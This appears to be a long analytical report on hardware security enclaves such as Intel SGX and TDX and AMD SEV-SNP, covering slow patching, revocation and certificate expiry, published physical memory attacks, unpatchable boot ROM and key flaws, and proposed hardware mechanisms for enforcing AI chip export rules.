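Suppose a film service sends its keys to enclaves on customers' computers, and 95 per cent of those customers have patched a flaw that lets attackers read enclaves. If the service still accepts the other 5 per cent, a pirate needs only one unpatched computer, and the keys are no safer than if nobody had patched. But requiring the patch would now cut off only one honest customer in twenty, whereas before anyone had patched it would have cut off all of them.

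### From Intel to the owner's machine

For years, new SGX microcode had to arrive in a BIOS update, so it went from Intel to the computer's manufacturer before it reached the owner. Van Schaik and colleagues measured how much delay the manufacturers added. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and found about 173,000 microcode updates in them. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a particular device.

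HP's median product got the fix 25 days after a flaw's disclosure, and Lenovo's got it after 125 days. The median across the six manufacturers was 52 days. Some products had the fix before the public knew about the flaw, while others did not get it for many months.

The true delays may have been longer, because the researchers counted only products that eventually got a fix and did not estimate how many never did. The figures could be wrong in either direction for other reasons. Manufacturers had deleted some old updates without recording their contents, which could make a fix look later than it was. The researchers also had to trust the dates on the manufacturers' websites.

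Ordinary software does much better. Li and colleagues found that developers had a fix by the day of disclosure for 78.8 per cent of vulnerabilities. For the SGX flaws, Microsoft sent out the microcode updates through Windows within a week in three of six cases, and the slowest took 83 days. But under EPID, an update through Windows could not raise the machine's version number, so the owner was protected but the machine still appeared out of date to remote parties.

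Nobody has measured how many owners installed the BIOS updates. Owners usually have to install them by hand, and a failed update can damage the motherboard, so the usual advice is to update only when absolutely necessary. Van Schaik and colleagues guessed that many machines never got the patches, which seems likely, but they could not check BIOS versions remotely.

### One seed for a whole network

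The same researchers studied how these delays affected two commercial products. The first was the SECRET network, a blockchain valued at about $150 million in October 2022. Blockchains can run smart contracts, programs that move digital assets automatically. On most blockchains, anyone can read all the data these programs use. SECRET ran its smart contracts inside SGX enclaves to keep users' balances and payments private.

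Each computer in the network, called a node, had to be able to run every contract. SECRET therefore gave all the enclaves the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which they computed the keys to the whole network's data. A new node received the seed after passing attestation and kept an encrypted copy on its disk, so it didn't need to pass again after a restart or an upgrade.

The ÆPIC Leak flaw became public on 9 August 2022. SECRET's community believed its network was safe because none of the processors in the original research supported the server software that SECRET's documentation called for. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a different processor that had the flaw, registered it as a node, and extracted the seed. Two months after the disclosure, Intel's attestation service still rated the server as trustworthy. Intel had planned to start marking such machines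 as out of date on 7 March 2023, another five months later.

Joining the network took little money and no special skill. Nodes that proposed new blocks had to deposit at least $35,100, but nodes that only ran contracts just had to pass attestation. With the seed, the researchers could have read every private balance and payment since SECRET introduced its contracts in September 2020. They decrypted only their own transactions and then destroyed the keys. The seed would not have let them steal ordinary funds or create new tokens, because SECRET didn't rely on SGX to prevent that.

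The researchers contacted SECRET's developers on 1 October, and by 4 October the developers had blocked all new nodes, according to the researchers' website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. On 2 November the developers began readmitting processors without the flaw. Intel brought its own date forward to 29 November for some machines, but the date for popular servers and desktops was January 2023.

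The freeze could not undo earlier registrations. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable computer before 4 October already had the encrypted seed on disk and could extract it even years later. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the registered nodes were potentially vulnerable, but SGX.Fail points out that a careful attacker could have prepared a machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. SECRET later moved to a new seed, which protects newer transactions. Older transactions remain on a public blockchain, encrypted with keys that anyone with the old seed can compute.

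SECRET relied on one master key, repeating the mistake of CSS, which gave every DVD player of a model the same keys. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended using several keys so that a single compromised machine would expose less. They also suggested admitting new nodes by invitation while a known flaw remains unfixed.

### PowerDVD and the keys to 4K discs

The second product was PowerDVD, the only program with a licence to play 4K Blu-ray discs on a computer. These discs use AACS 2, and PowerDVD kept its AACS 2 keys inside an SGX enclave. Its maker, CyberLink, sent the keys from a server to each customer's enclave only after attestation, so it could have refused any machine with a known flaw.

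CyberLink's server accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. The researchers extracted the attestation key from a computer without the patch for Foreshadow, a 2018 attack. They used the key to pass off ordinary software as PowerDVD's enclave, and the server sent that software a set of AACS 2 keys. The researchers then used those keys to play an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux computer without SGX. The attack worked because CyberLink chose not to require the patch, which Intel had released in 2018.

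CyberLink had commercial reasons for that decision. Its customers wanted to watch films, and many would not have known how to update a BIOS. In 2007, by contrast, AACS LA could insist on new versions of WinDVD and PowerDVD because customers only had to download a program. Intel had also dropped SGX from its 11th and 12th generation processors for consumer PCs, so the computers that could play 4K discs were already aging and becoming fewer. SGX.Fail predicted that CyberLink would keep accepting unpatched machines.

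As a compromise, the researchers suggested that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups, give each group different AACS keys, and use the tracing features of AACS 2.1 to work out which group a pirated film came from. Revoking that group's keys would interrupt only a few honest customers. A pirate could still extract keys again on another old computer, but each theft would be less useful.

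### The developer's dilemma

CyberLink faced a choice that van Schaik and colleagues call the "developer's dilemma". A company can either refuse unpatched machines and lose honest users, or accept them and lose the protection it wanted from SGX.

The survey suggests how long a strict rule could lock out customers who are willing to comply. Suppose a service has a million customers, spread evenly over the products of a manufacturer whose median time to release a patch is 52 days. If the service requires each patch from the day the flaw is disclosed, half a million customers still can't comply after 52 days. The six flaws in the survey became public on five dates between May 2018 and November 2020. A computer that had all six, and waited 52 days for a fix each time, would have failed the check for a total of 260 days.

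Waiting is also dangerous. By the time SECRET's developers froze registration, exploit code for ÆPIC Leak had been public for weeks, and SGX.Fail found inexpensive, widely sold PCs that had the flaw and still passed SECRET's checks. Patches can also cause problems. Intel planned to start requiring one set of updates on 19 July 2022 but postponed this after some products malfunctioned, aiming for a new date no later than 18 April 2023. Intel said the malfunctions didn't make the patches less effective, so until enforcement began, owners could have a working repair that attestation didn't require.

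### Intel's twelve-month default

Under EPID, Intel had to settle the dilemma for everyone. Remote parties sent their quotes to Intel's service, which applied one grace period to all of them. Intel recalls that some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none at all. DCAP, the newer scheme, lets the verifier (whoever checks the quote) decide. The verifier downloads Intel's signed list of the patch levels that count as up to date, and can add its own rules.

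Intel offers the list in two versions. The "early" version changes when Intel discloses a flaw. The "standard" version changes later, and a verifier that doesn't ask for the early one gets the standard one. The gap used to be six to eight weeks. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, reported that it grew to six months for the recovery of March 2024 and to twelve months for that of November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation software, but Intel's own table confirms the twelve months:

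| Recovery | Early list requires the patches from | Standard list requires them from |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In early December 2026, a verifier with the default settings therefore still uses recovery 20. A server that lacks February's patches for TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines, can pass as up to date until February 2027. Intel (2026) disclosed further TDX flaws in August and rated them high severity, so by then those flaws will have been public for six months.

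Intel defends grace periods by arguing that an immediate change could deny service to a large percentage of a company's users. Cloud companies need time to update thousands of servers, and their customers may also have to update programs. These are good reasons for some delay, but it's harder to see why the default should be a year. The slowest manufacturer in the survey had fixed half its products in 125 days, and Intel now lets operating systems install some of the patches without a new BIOS.

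The people at risk during that year mostly don't control the patching. The cloud company decides when to patch, and patching takes staff time and interrupts its service. If somebody exploits the flaw first, the loss falls on the customer whose data is in the enclave and on the people the data describes, such as the patients in the medical imaging service from the start of this report.

Until April 2025, even a careful customer could miss the problem, because Intel treated several versions of the list as valid at once and a verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell which one it had. A cloud company could put off patching for a year and supply the older list, and Beekman warned that the customer would not notice. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the newest lists, but verifiers have to check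 them.

Cloud companies sometimes add their own delay. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* explains that Azure may lag behind Intel's list so that customers who patch slowly don't fail attestation. The default on that page was a list from November 2020, although customers could choose one as recent as February 2023. Google wrote in a security review of TDX that customers can delegate the checking but "must ultimately own that decision".

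Old lists can cause failures as well as prevent them, because each list expires. In *Azure THIM has expired* (Curtis, 2025), a customer reported that their services could not start because Azure was supplying a list from 2023 that was no longer valid. Verifiers who chose the strict option also had trouble. For several weeks in 2025, Intel's early list for recovery 19 wrongly included a BIOS update requirement for machines that needed only a simpler patch, as Scott_R_Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*.

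Revoking an individual machine's key is faster, but it depends on verifiers in the same way. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists to block a genuine attestation key that researchers were using to produce fake quotes. A checking tool that came with the researchers' software kept accepting the fake quotes because it used a stored copy of the old list.

### Secure Boot, where the owner wants the protection

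Most modern PCs have Secure Boot, which makes it harder for malware to take control before Windows does. When the PC starts, its firmware checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system. Unlike copy protection, Secure Boot mainly protects the machine's owner, so revocation ought to be easier.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes two lists kept in the firmware. The allowed list includes certificates from Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer. Microsoft updates the revocation list, which is called the DBX. If Microsoft revokes a program that the PC still needs, the PC won't start.

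In July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB2, the program that starts most Linux systems. Even after GRUB2 was corrected, an attacker could install an old copy whose signature was still valid. Even most PCs that had only ever run Windows would accept the old copy. The industry added three certificates and 150 file fingerprints to the DBX revocation list, which used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC reserves for it. Two more incidents of that size would have nearly filled the list. Linux developers then gave their boot programs generation numbers, so that one short entry can revoke every version below a certain number. SGX's security version numbers work similarly.

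The BlackLotus malware posed the same problem for Windows, because attackers could use old, validly signed copies of Microsoft's boot manager. Microsoft released a fix on 9 May 2023, but it was disabled by default and gave no protection until the owner had followed a series of manual steps, according to Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023). Microsoft planned to enforce the fix in three phases.

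Microsoft had good reason to be slow. It intended to revoke the 2011 certificate it had used to sign Windows boot managers, which makes a PC reject the sound ones along with the flawed ones. The owner therefore has to add a new certificate from 2023 and install a boot manager signed with it before revoking the old certificate. Microsoft warned that the PC would then no longer start from recovery discs, USB sticks or network servers that still had the old software.

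The change is hardest to make on PCs that start from a network server. An organisation can't put the new boot manager on the server until every PC that starts from it trusts the new certificate, and a PC that revokes the old certificate before the server has the new boot manager can't start from it. The change also depends on each PC's firmware. Microsoft said it could not test every combination of hardware and firmware, so it asked organisations to try the change on at least one device of each type first.

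A test programme for the revocation followed in March 2024. In July 2025, 26 months after the first release, Microsoft's notice *CVE-2023-24932 Secure Boot Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* still described the protections as not enabled by default. They had arrived with the monthly Windows updates, whereas SGX patches often failed to reach the machine.

### When the certificates expired

An expiry date seems a firmer threat than revocation because it arrives without anyone deciding on it. Notebookcheck listed three expiry dates in 2026 for Microsoft's 2011 certificates: 24 June for the one that authorises changes to the two lists, 27 June for the one that covers other companies' boot software, and 19 October for the one that signs the Windows boot manager.

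PCs that missed the replacements kept working. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026), published twelve days after the last date, confirmed that expired certificates do not stop Windows from starting. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), these PCs can still install ordinary Windows updates but can no longer receive new revocations or fixes for the boot manager.

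The expiry therefore weakened the defence but left the old software running. Microsoft can't send new revocations to a PC without the new certificates, so the PC keeps trusting any flawed boot manager it hasn't already revoked. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) called this a "degraded security state" and warned that newer operating systems and hardware might eventually fail to load. For most owners that is a distant problem, and they would have noticed nothing on the day of expiry.

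Microsoft tried to get the new certificates to everyone in time, and most supported PCs received them automatically. Those left out were mainly machines that were already hard to repair. Some needed a firmware update that their manufacturers no longer provided. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*, Windows 10 machines without paid extended support would not get the certificates either. Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that in July, after the first two dates had passed, Microsoft blocked the update on certain older devices because it was failing.

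A similar deadline is coming in May and June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates PCs use to recognise its update servers will expire then. PCs whose owners ignore this may lose their connection to Windows Update, and could then no longer receive the fix automatically.

### What makes a threat to revoke credible

Owners have little reason to patch if they expect the rule-maker to back down and keep accepting unpatched machines. A rule-maker that looks only at its own interests will refuse those machines when D, the loss it expects from continuing to accept them, is greater than nv, where n is the number of honest users it would cut off and v is its own loss for each of them.

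SECRET's developers took three days to act. For them, D was large because privacy was the main thing the network offered, and nv was small because the freeze turned away new nodes but left existing ones running. Microsoft waited for years, since v could mean a PC that doesn't start and n was very large.

Film studios bear much of the damage from stolen AACS keys, so CyberLink has less reason to refuse unpatched machines. Suppose 100,000 customers can't patch and each is worth $50 to CyberLink, so refusing them would cost it $5 million. If accepting them would cost the studios $20 million and CyberLink only $1 million, refusing would be better overall, but CyberLink would accept them. A threat to refuse unpatched machines is more believable if whoever suffers the loss makes the decision, or if a contract makes the company that accepts the machines pay for the damage. AACS LA could set a firm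 date in 2007 partly because it answered to the studios and didn't sell the players itself.

The other way to make the threat believable is to reduce n before the deadline. Automatic patches do this, and so do small groups of keys, which let the rule-maker exclude a few machines at a time. A strict default would also help. Under Intel's present arrangement, a verifier that chooses to be stricter than its competitors may lose customers to them. If the standard list changed for everyone after, say, four months, no verifier would lose business by following it. Some machines would still miss the date, but their owners could not find a more lenient service that used Intel's defaults.

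Even when refusal is certain, it only matters if the machine needs something from the party refusing it. A pirate with a revoked player needs new keys for each new film. But a SECRET node that already had the seed on its disk needed nothing more to read the network's past data, and a PC with expired certificates can still start Windows.

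## Flaws below the reach of any update

Intel and Microsoft were slow to enforce their patches, but some flaws can't be patched at all. They lie in parts of a machine that no update can change, such as its circuits, the boot code that the factory stores permanently, or the keys it burns into the chip. In other cases, the designers deliberately chose not to defend against a certain kind of attack and left out the circuits that would have stopped it.

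Manufacturers can sometimes repair even a flaw of this kind, as Intel did when it used microcode to work around circuit flaws. Whether they can usually depends on having another part of the machine that they can still update, that the attacker doesn't control, and that can make up for the flawed part.

### Boot code that nobody can rewrite

When a phone or games console starts, its processor first runs a small program called the boot ROM. The boot ROM, which is part of the root of trust, checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after that. Manufacturers make the boot ROM unchangeable so that attackers can't replace it, but this also stops manufacturers from fixing flaws in it.

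In April 2018 Katherine Temkin and a group called ReSwitched disclosed a mistake in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console. Anyone with a Switch and a cable could run their own code before the console had checked any signatures. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles. It could update their system software, but that software loaded only after the flawed code had run.

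Nintendo could repair only the consoles it had not yet sold, by having the factory add a small correction to the boot ROM before locking the chip. Corrected consoles reached shops within months. For consoles already sold, Nintendo relied on bans and legal action. It banned consoles from its online service if it caught them running pirated games, though they could still play those games offline. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, who had helped sell piracy devices for the Switch, to 40 months in prison.

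A similar flaw was less serious for Apple. In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. The attack requires a cable, and its effect lasts only until the phone restarts. It also doesn't unlock the owner's data, because a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, releases the key to that data only after someone enters the passcode. Apple used this separation in 2020, when it changed the Secure Enclave's software so that the iPhone 8 and X do not unlock the data if someone has started the phone in the way the attack requires.

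This helped against thieves but much less against owners. An owner who wants to install software that Apple forbids can switch off the passcode and repeat the attack after every restart. The flaw was therefore a limited problem for protecting Apple's customers but a permanent one for enforcing Apple's rules on them.

### A flaw in the update channel itself

In early 2025, researchers at Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD's processors check new microcode. The check relied on a key that should have been secret, but AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication. Someone with administrator access to a computer could therefore pass off their own microcode as AMD's. To prove it, the researchers made a processor's random number generator always return 4.

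AMD was able to repair the flaw in its microcode update check, even though an attacker who controls that check could reject the correction. Microcode disappears when the computer restarts, and AMD's chips contain a separate security processor that starts before the main one. After a BIOS update, the security processor installs a corrected check before any other software can load microcode. Attestation can then show a remote party whether a server has the correction.

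AMD could do this only because the security processor checks its own firmware differently. If the security processor's boot ROM had contained the same mistake, no earlier code could have corrected it.

### Keys burned into the chip

Intel's TCB recovery computes each new SGX key from root secrets that the factory burns into the processor. In August 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced that they had extracted both secrets, the root provisioning key and the root seal key.

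Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines without the latest patches, and had used flaws that Intel had fixed, some dating back to 2017. Among processor families with SGX, those flaws affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Intel added that the extracted key was encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would work only for the machine it came from.

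The last point is Intel's best defence, because each processor's root keys are random. The encryption is less reassuring, since the processor must be able to decrypt the key to use it. The patches also depend on the computer's manufacturer. Intel advised manufacturers to finish locking their machines at the factory and to turn on a feature that controls firmware versions.

If someone obtains a processor's decrypted root key, TCB recovery can't make that processor trustworthy again. Intel would have to exclude it permanently, and an honest owner would have to buy another.

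### Why servers can't tell old data from new

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. TEEs encrypt this data, but encryption alone doesn't guarantee that it is current, a property called freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without this guarantee to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Suppose an enclave stores a balance of $100 and later changes it to $20. If an attacker can make the old encrypted block reappear, it will decrypt correctly to $100.

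Intel's original SGX for PCs did guarantee freshness. The processor kept a counter for each block of memory and raised it with every write, so an old block failed the check. The counters didn't all fit inside the processor, so most were stored in ordinary memory and protected by further counters. The top few counters in this hierarchy stayed inside the processor, where nobody could alter them from outside.

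This takes more storage and more checking as memory grows. If each block is 64 bytes and each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, the counters take up about one-seventh as much space as the data. That is 73 megabytes of counters in eight layers for 512 megabytes of data, and about 146 gigabytes in twelve layers for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor has to check every layer to verify what it reads.

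Servers need to protect whole virtual machines, so Intel gave up the counters. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that dropping them helped raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. It also introduced a second weakness, because without a changing counter in the calculation, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can't read that text directly but can recognise repeats and gradually work out what some of them mean.

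### Four attacks on server memory

Researchers exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Two of the attacks only monitor the memory traffic, while the other two interfere with it. All four also require the attacker to control the server's system software.

| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | Memory | What the attacker obtained |
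|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | $50 | DDR4 | Access to memory protected by SGX and by SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Keys for SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Forged TDX attestation; control over TDX memory; interference with SGX and SEV-SNP |

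Earlier work had put the cost of intercepting server memory traffic at about $170,000, and some companies argued that only well-equipped laboratories could carry out such attacks. Chuang and colleagues carried out theirs, TEE.fail, with second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could afford. The equipment is also quick to install, and an account quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, described TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

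Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack extended the approach to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, which use DDR5, the next generation of memory. Buying a newer server therefore protected against this kind of attack for only about a month.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from servers that Intel rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. Raising the version number would not help, because an attacker could extract the resulting new key in the same way. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it has identified the key, as it did with one in November 2025, but the attacker can repeat the attack on another server.

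The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, without breaking the chips themselves. Nvidia's scheme relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which SecurityWeek describes as its trust anchor. Chuang and colleagues forged that part, so they could present an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's checks while running with no protection.

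Chuang and colleagues also returned to the SECRET network, which had replaced its leaked seed in 2022 but still shared one master key among all its validators. They used their interposer to extract a private key from a single node's enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key again.

DDRop makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using old data. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key. They can start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace the record of its contents with that of a trusted machine, and Intel's genuine firmware then signs a false attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first interposer attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read it. An optional TDX mode with stronger checks stops an attacker from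 reading other customers' memory in this way, but it doesn't prevent the false attestation.

The $159 price covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not assembly or research. De Meulemeester and colleagues published the designs and firmware, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the research. In the formula F + cN, F has fallen sharply, but c still includes a visit to each server the attacker wants to spy on. An attacker who only wants to forge attestations needs just one server, which can be their own.

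### What "out of scope" means

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans to mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel gave the same reason. AMD also gave it in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, for an attack that requires access to the motherboard. Both companies accept that the attacks work but maintain that they never promised to stop them.

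That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers and other tenants, but not for a customer who chose the technology to avoid trusting the data centre's operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might get the brief access an attack needs, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit, and authorities who can compel the operator to cooperate. On some blockchain networks, an attacker doesn't need to get past a guard because anyone can join with a machine at home.

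A threat model sets out which attacks a vendor promises to defend against, but the vendor can also fix flaws outside it. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for another attack that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described it as outside the threat model. AMD could fix that flaw because it was in firmware, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine in current processors. The Battering RAM researchers likewise confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates could not fix the weakness they exploited.

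De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it. The attack needs the same kind of access as the 2025 attacks, so it would also fall outside the threat model the companies defended that year. Even if they widened that model, a microcode update could not add freshness to Intel's existing processors.

Customers can partly defend themselves. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers recommended changing the software inside the protected area, but that this was likely to be expensive. Some blockchain services have instead begun to check that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. Both methods make the attack harder, but they require trusting whoever guards the building, which many of these services had hoped to avoid.

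### Mior and Skyfall, which AMD can patch

Two attacks published in November 2026 achieved similar results against SEV-SNP without an interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker can interfere with a server's startup so that part of the table recording who owns each page of memory is never filled in. The hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can then read and change their protected memory or obtain false attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

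Mior requires control of the BIOS and of a device such as a graphics card. This is a lot of access, but AMD can't call it out of scope, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an operator who has tampered with the BIOS.

Skyfall also requires control of the hypervisor. It reads data left inside the processor, and the researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The attack builds on a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes. As with SGAxe on Intel's processors, a machine could have every patch then available and still leak data.

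AMD can repair both. It lists new security firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, each dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. But server manufacturers also need new platform firmware, which AMD planned to give them in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for a BIOS update, a step that also delayed many SGX patches.

The repairs may not last long. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* had already addressed another flaw that let an attacker redirect memory traffic, and some of the Mior researchers had previously found two other ways to corrupt the same table during startup. Still, each patch forces attackers to find a new flaw, whereas an attacker using DDRop can keep using the same device on the same model of server for as long as anyone trusts that model.

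A flaw can also go unfixed because the manufacturer no longer writes updates for an old processor, even if a patch is possible. In August 2026 a researcher reported that attackers might be able to change certain memory settings on two old families of AMD processors. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) offered no fix because security support for those processors had ended.

### Replacing the hardware

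Pay television provides an example of successful replacement. DirecTV, an American satellite operator, introduced four generations of smart cards between 1994 and 2002, by which time it had more than ten million customers. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it also broadcast a signal that permanently disabled many hacked cards.

Suppose a new card costs $10 to make and post. Replacing ten million cards would cost $100 million, but each customer probably pays more than $10 for a month's subscription. Once the new cards have arrived, the operator changes the keys for its broadcasts and the old cards stop working entirely, because live television has no equivalent of the older discs that a revoked Blu-ray player can still decrypt.

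None of this carries over easily to server memory. The encryption engine is inside the processor, so replacing it means replacing a part that may cost thousands of dollars. Chuang and colleagues also wrote that combining large protected memories with the old guarantees still needs research, so for now a customer who threw away a vulnerable server would have no obvious replacement to buy.

Many manufacturers just wait for customers to replace their devices. If owners keep phones for four years on average and replace them at random times, the share of flawed phones still in use after seven years is e^(−7/4), or about 17 per cent. Replacement reduces the number of people a thief can attack. It does little against someone who wants to break a rule on their own device, because they can look for an old one second-hand. Buyers who wanted to run unauthorised software on a Switch had good reason to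 seek out the early consoles.

### When giving up a scheme renews it

Intel has decided to abandon SGX altogether. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, SGX began as a way to enforce DRM on desktop computers and only later moved to the cloud. After Intel dropped it from consumer processors in 2021, new PCs could not play 4K Blu-ray discs. CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, advised customers with older PCs not to move to Windows 11 or install the latest Intel drivers if they wanted to keep watching their discs, even though the system depended on updates for its security.

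On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids processors would be its last server processors to include SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel would focus on TDX instead, while supporting existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

Abandoning a broken scheme restores protection if the replacement removes the flaw and the old hardware can no longer get whatever the rule protects. The pay television card swaps usually met both conditions, until someone broke the next card. Removing SGX from new PCs met neither condition, because nothing better replaced it and CyberLink kept sending keys to old PCs, even unpatched ones. Pirates could still use an old PC, while honest customers who bought a new one could not use it to play discs they owned.

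The move from SGX to TDX has a better chance, since TDX gives customers a working alternative, but it doesn't solve the memory problem. On 30 September 2025, the blockchain company Phala responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX and Nvidia's technology. It described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks" (Phala, 2025). Four weeks later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which broke TDX and defeated the protection of applications built with Phala's software.

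TDX's attestations still depend on an SGX enclave for signing, so Intel will also need another way to sign them before it can sell a server processor without SGX.

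## What AI chips are being asked to enforce, and which parts could be repaired

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has little control over a chip once a buyer has it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that report on or limit its location or use. Their supporters hope to use them to enforce export rules after the sale.

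Some of these mechanisms would only report a failed check to a regulator, leaving the owner with a working chip. Others would slow or stop the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) used published documents to rate the maturity of 20 mechanisms. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

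### Timing a signal to locate a chip

To check where a chip is, a trusted server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the server, called a landmark, measures the round-trip time. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the reply therefore came from at most 150t kilometres away.

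Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the landmark. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away.

Real signals take indirect routes through cables and network equipment, which makes the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as putting the precision at about 20 miles at best. That can distinguish Malaysia from China but can't identify a building. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari also rates the software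 version of this check as near-term.

The timing helps only if no one has extracted the device key from the chip. A smuggler who had the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer on time in place of a chip in China.

### Licences that run out

An expiring licence is a signed permission that a chip needs in order to run and that lapses unless someone renews it. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. It works roughly like this:

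1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to the regulator with the chip's identity.
2. The regulator signs a licence for that chip and that number, which allows a fixed amount of use.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature and counts down the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the firmware disables the chip until the owner supplies a new licence.

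The random number stops the owner from using a licence twice. The chip doesn't have to be online, because someone can carry the licence to it. Petrie's design needs three features that are already fairly common: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against rollback, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all three. Petrie accepted that physical attacks could defeat the design, but thought they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

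Ansari describes a similar scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of about 100 licensed ones. Intel already sells a comparable product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for customers who pay.

A licence is easier to bypass than AACS revocation. A revoked Blu-ray player lacks a key it needs to decrypt the film, whereas an AI chip without a licence still has all the circuits it needs to do calculations. If an attacker makes the firmware skip the licence check, the chip no longer needs a licence.

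Petrie has also designed a hardware version that would be harder to bypass. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each check licences and control a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without, so an attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But the key that the blocks use to check licences would be hardwired into each of them, so nobody could change it after manufacture.

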